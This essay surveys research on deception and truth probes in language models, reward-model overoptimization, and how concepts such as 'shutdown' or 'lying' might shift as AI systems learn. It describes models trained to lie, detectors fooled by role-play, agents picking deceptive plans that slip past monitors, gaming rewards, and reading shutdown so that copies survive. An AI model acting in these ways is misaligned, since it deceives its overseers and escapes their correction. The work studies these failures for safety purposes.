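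Most experiments test for misplaced boundaries, because researchers need cases with known answers.

### Rewording true and false statements

Truth is a popular test case because a system that represents it reliably would be easier to check for deception. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether a statement is true. They score the probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 100%, guessing scores 50%, and a score near 0% means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

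Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether ten language models still separated true statements from false ones when the statements were reworded. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 96%. The scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, which the researchers measured by how low a probability the model assigned to each sentence.

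If a probe trained on one kind of text fails on another, the probe may be at fault rather than the network. Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by training new probes on the altered statements. A low score then suggests that the network itself no longer separates true from false, at least in a way a small classifier can find. The scores fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most sensitive to wording, and Gemma 3 4B was the least.

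Part of this decline is unsurprising, since enough typos make a sentence hard for people to read too. Translation also lowered the scores, which is harder to explain because the translated sentences were no less probable under the model than the originals. Vagueness can't be the cause, since the statements were all clearly true or false.

Statements about sociology and marketing held up better than those about history, and negating simple statements barely affected one type of probe. The set of statements that count as true therefore seems more stable in some subjects than in others.

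### Detectors that learned something else

A probe can also fail on new inputs because it has learned a different concept that happened to match truth in its training data. This selection error looks like a misplaced boundary until someone identifies the other concept.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such errors in eight earlier probes. They had three language models answer factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. On the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 86% and 94%. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction.

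The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character instruction. One probe's score fell from 90% to 33% and another's from 86% to 44%, though two others stayed close to 90%. Another test separated truth from following instructions. The model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 50%, some as low as 3%, because they favoured the answer that followed the instructions. The exception ranked every pair the wrong way round in a different test.

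von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 98% both with and without the shared character instruction, and 100% on the test with brackets. This is encouraging for the reply from concepts, because Llama did represent something close to truth and better examples were enough to find it. But the researchers had chosen those examples to remove the very confusions they were testing for, and other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on the test with brackets and two similar ones, yet scored only 17% when the true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

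Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the cause in a simple game. A model receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and should reveal it to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is also the required answer, so a probe trained only on allies receives the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect truth or the required answer. The two answers are opposite with a rival, so a probe that scores *a* there as a detector of truth must score 1 − *a* as a detector of the required answer.

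Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival in the test. A probe trained only on allies then scored 0.6% at detecting the truth on rivals, which means it scored 99.4% at detecting the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 100% at detecting the truth, so the network still contained it. But the prompt had stated the secret, and the second probe may only have found a stored copy of it.

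In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same activations from Llama 3.1 8B. He had trained one with that test's prompt and the other with a slightly different prompt. Both classified new ally cases perfectly, but they ranked the unfamiliar rival cases in nearly opposite orders, with one scoring 8% and the other 98.6%.

Developers face the same problem when they train an objective instead of a probe. As with the coin in CoinRun, they need examples in which the honest answer differs from the one the instructions call for.

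### One concept of deception or many

Training probes on more varied data often makes them much more reliable under distribution shift. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to detect deception in four sizes of Gemma 3. The probes scored at least 99.8% on ordinary text, but those for the largest model fell to chance when it wrote in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a Shakespearean character's. When Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the new probes averaged 98% on the other four in both models he tried this on.

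Even with varied styles, the probes may not have detected deception itself. Kumar produced the deceptive examples by instructing the models to lie, and in 29% to 41% of them the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these cases just as highly as real lies, so they may have detected an intention to deceive, or merely an instruction to do so.

Probes trained on one kind of deception also worked poorly on others. In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored only 15% on cases where the model's statements contradicted its own estimated beliefs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved on the standard probe by only about 3 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each kind with hindsight would have improved on it by about 11.

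*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these failures with the successes. It describes directions in activation space that track truth across many subjects, a few, or only one. Probes usually transferred well between subjects but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the subjects together did well, so a general direction exists. Post-training, the stage that turns a model into a chat assistant, moved sycophantic lies further from the other kinds.

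*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that truth directions also depend on the layer, the task and the instructions. They emerge in earlier layers for factual statements than for problems that require reasoning.

A developer who wants a system to value truth therefore has several candidate concepts of truth, much as Steiner feared. The experiments don't show whether these candidates form a long list or a continuum. Either way, a system could learn a version of truthfulness that works on factual questions but doesn't cover flattery.

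### A direction that reverses during a conversation

The meaning of a direction in a network can change even when the network's parameters stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two example questions with false answers. After this, the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

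The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the situation called for, as in Jayabahu's game. They trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to work with and without the instruction. They then gave Gemma the text of longer conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

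To follow the changes, Lampinen and colleagues calculated a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer and the sum runs over all questions q. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. For general science questions the margin stayed positive in both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative.

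Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy on related questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

The role the model plays seems to matter more than the content of the text. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed, while a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing what it knew or believed. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion, although the researchers tested only a few conversations.

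If an agent's objective used this direction, what counts as meeting the objective could change during a conversation, and more precise training wouldn't prevent it. The network may still have a more stable direction elsewhere. The improved probe from von Klinski and colleagues kept working while models played characters with false beliefs, but only in single exchanges. Lampinen's probe had also passed its first test, on opposite day, before it failed in longer conversations. A direction that holds under one kind of shift is therefore only weak evidence that it will hold under another.

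### Choosing the best of many plans

An agent that searches for good plans can make rare errors common. Suppose it generates a number of candidate plans, discards those that a concept detector classifies as deceptive, and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains. The detector wrongly accepts one candidate in 10,000, and these plans score higher than all the others, perhaps because deceiving people is profitable. If the agent considers N independent candidates, it picks a deceptive plan whenever at least one slips through, which has a probability of

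1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

The probability is about 0.1% with 10 candidates, 9.5% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000, and 99.995% with 100,000. The detector is equally accurate in every case, but the agent is more likely to find one of the detector's rare mistakes when it searches more candidates.

This assumes that the candidates are independent and that the detector's error rate stays the same. If many plans are near copies of each other, their errors will also cluster, and the probability rises more slowly. Most of the effect depends on how well the wrongly accepted plans score. Suppose the scores of the other plans follow a normal distribution, and the detector accepts all of them.

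| Scores of wrongly accepted plans | Chance of picking one from 10 candidates | Chance of picking one from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as other plans on average | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Three standard deviations higher on average | 0.09% | 57% |
| Always higher than the others | 0.1% | 99.995% |

If the deceptive plans that the detector wrongly accepts score no better than the other accepted plans, searching through more candidates doesn't change how often the agent picks a deceptive one. The top row would still be worse with a stricter detector that made the same number of mistakes but accepted only 1% of all candidates, because deceptive plans would then make up 1% of the accepted ones and the agent would pick one about 1% of the time.

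Experiments on language models have shown a similar effect. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly for high scores from a small model, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell.

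When they chose the best of n answers, the large model's score closely followed

score = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

where d measures how far selection moves the answers from the language model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the improvement is 0.83 for the best of 10, peaks at 1.0 for about the best of 150, and falls to 0.61 for the best of 100,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but the small models remained imperfect substitutes for the large one.

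Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that answers also got worse under methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proves that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, a language model can earn arbitrarily high rewards without becoming any more useful, even under a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If such errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty still improves the answers. The reward models that Kwa and his colleagues examined appeared to be of this safer kind, but they cautioned that future ones might not be.

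The table shows the same dependence on the highest-scoring errors. A detector's average accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under a strong search. Developers also need to know whether the inputs it gets wrong are the ones an agent would be most rewarded for finding.

Wentworth applies this to whole objectives when he compares his views with Yudkowsky's. If an AI system's concepts are very different from human ones, an accurate translation of "human" into its concepts might be too long for training to instil. A system whose goal is to keep humans around might then replace people with something that fits its own concept of "human" but takes fewer resources. Wentworth thinks there is a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien these concepts will be.

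Yudkowsky replied to the essay that AI systems may well share human concepts such as "electron". He expects much larger differences over concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand", and thinks that human values and corrigibility depend heavily on such concepts. A commenter answered that anything predicting people will need a model of their values. But a model that predicts people well in ordinary situations could still be wrong about the unusual ones that a powerful search would find.

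### Trees, cells and souls

Wentworth argues that concepts need not break as a system learns more. When people discovered under a microscope that wood was made of cells, they didn't conclude that the things in their gardens had never been trees. They had been referring to those things all along, without knowing everything about them. An AI system whose objective mentions trees could likewise learn about cells and continue to value the same trees.

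This is a good answer when a discovery applies equally to everything a concept covers. All trees turned out to have cells, so nobody had to decide which ones still counted as trees. Jade was harder because it turned out to be two different minerals. Sometimes a discovery shows that nothing matches the old concept.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* gives an example of such a discovery. An eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat asks a modern visitor whether animals have souls. The visitor doesn't believe in souls, but "no" could mislead the altruist, who wants to know whether animals matter morally. "Yes" might be more helpful, though the visitor considers it literally false. The visitor could also explain modern ideas about suffering and moral status, but the altruist might not accept them as an answer.

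The essay applies this to a proposal for controlling AI systems. Developers would find the network's concept of what they want, such as "what the user intends", and direct its search for plans towards that concept. This could fail, according to the essay, because networks learn concepts only as precisely as their training tasks require. The system might do the right thing for a while, then learn finer concepts that extend the original one in different ways.

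The concept of shutdown could split like this. Suppose an agent runs as a single program during training and learns to allow people to shut it down. Later it learns about backups, copies and successors. "Shutting down" could now mean that this program stops, that every copy stops, or that nothing continues the agent's work. All three meanings applied to the same cases during training, so even perfectly precise training wouldn't have distinguished between them. The three may be entirely discrete, but that doesn't determine which one the agent will use, because the original concept was equally close to all of them.

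The essay suggests refining the target throughout training, so that the system learns each finer distinction together with the developers' choice about it. The developers need a good specification of what they want, and they have to recognise each distinction before the system relies on it. A commenter replied that language models learn what people mean from vast amounts of human writing, so developers could point to a concept in plain English, but conceded that other text in the prompt can easily disrupt this. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found during conversations suggest the concern is serious.

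### Hedging and asking

Other commenters proposed that an agent could hedge between the possible extensions. Suppose plan A scores 10 under one reading of its objective and 1 under another, plan B scores 4 under both, and plan C scores 9 and 2. An agent that maximises the worst score picks B. One that maximises the sum of the logarithms picks C, which gets about 2.89, against 2.77 for B and 2.30 for A. The second rule has an advantage because the agent still cares about improvements under the reading where it scores higher. Both rules require the agent to know the possible readings, and one commenter doubted that it could keep track of so many.

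An agent could also decline to act, or ask people, whenever it isn't clear whether a concept applies. This is probably the best answer to vagueness, because people can decide cases that their earlier usage left open. It would also help with splits if the agent told people about a new distinction before acting on it. They might need a long explanation first, as the altruist would, and their answer might depend on how the agent explained the choice.

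Asking people works less well for errors that the agent doesn't notice. A detector can be wrong with high confidence, and a search will tend to find those cases. In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose the agent consults people on half of the deceptive plans that the detector would have accepted, and they reject all of those. If the remaining deceptive plans still score highest, the best of 100,000 plans is deceptive 99.3% of the time. To reduce that to about 1%, the agent would have to catch all but one in a thousand of the deceptive plans that the detector would have accepted. Limiting the search to 100 plans would also reduce it to about 1%, even if the agent caught none of them.

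### When adequate reliability might be enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a system's concepts need to match human ones at all. He makes the argument in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts that a small flaw could be disastrous in a powerful system that pursues its own long-term goals. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely, and he thinks these can tolerate more error.

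Their safety would depend mainly on refusing certain actions, such as lying to their developers or resisting shutdown. An agent that refuses to lie checks whether an action would be a lie and, if so, doesn't do it, rather than searching for the future with the fewest lies. It would refuse to tell one lie now even if that would prevent five later. Its concept of lying could differ somewhat from the human one, provided that it leads to refusal in the dangerous situations the agent actually meets.

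Carlsmith compares an AI system's refusals with image classifiers. Carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, but classifiers can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data. People don't agree about every picture either. Refusals would similarly need to be right often enough when a mistake would be catastrophic.

The comparison works best when nothing is searching for the classifier's mistakes. Carlsmith recognises that an agent with a demanding goal might search for them. If it can't lie, it may look for a plan that misleads people without meeting its own definition of a lie. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. It resembles the case in which an agent never wants to deceive anyone but picks, from many plans, the most profitable one its detector allows.

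His answer relies partly on limiting what the agent can do. Developers can restrict its access to dangerous options, so that it has fewer and less attractive chances to misbehave. The agent may also dislike the risk of failure, or be satisfied enough with safe options not to look further. A refusal that fails once in 10,000 cases could then be adequate for an agent that considers ten plans, but not for one that searches 100,000 and finds that the forbidden ones serve its goals best.

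Carlsmith's argument is therefore most convincing for systems of intermediate ability, which are also the ones he most wants developers to make safe. He hopes they can help with the research needed to make later systems safe. More capable systems search more widely and are more likely to discover distinctions that their training never settled. Carlsmith himself calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power over people.
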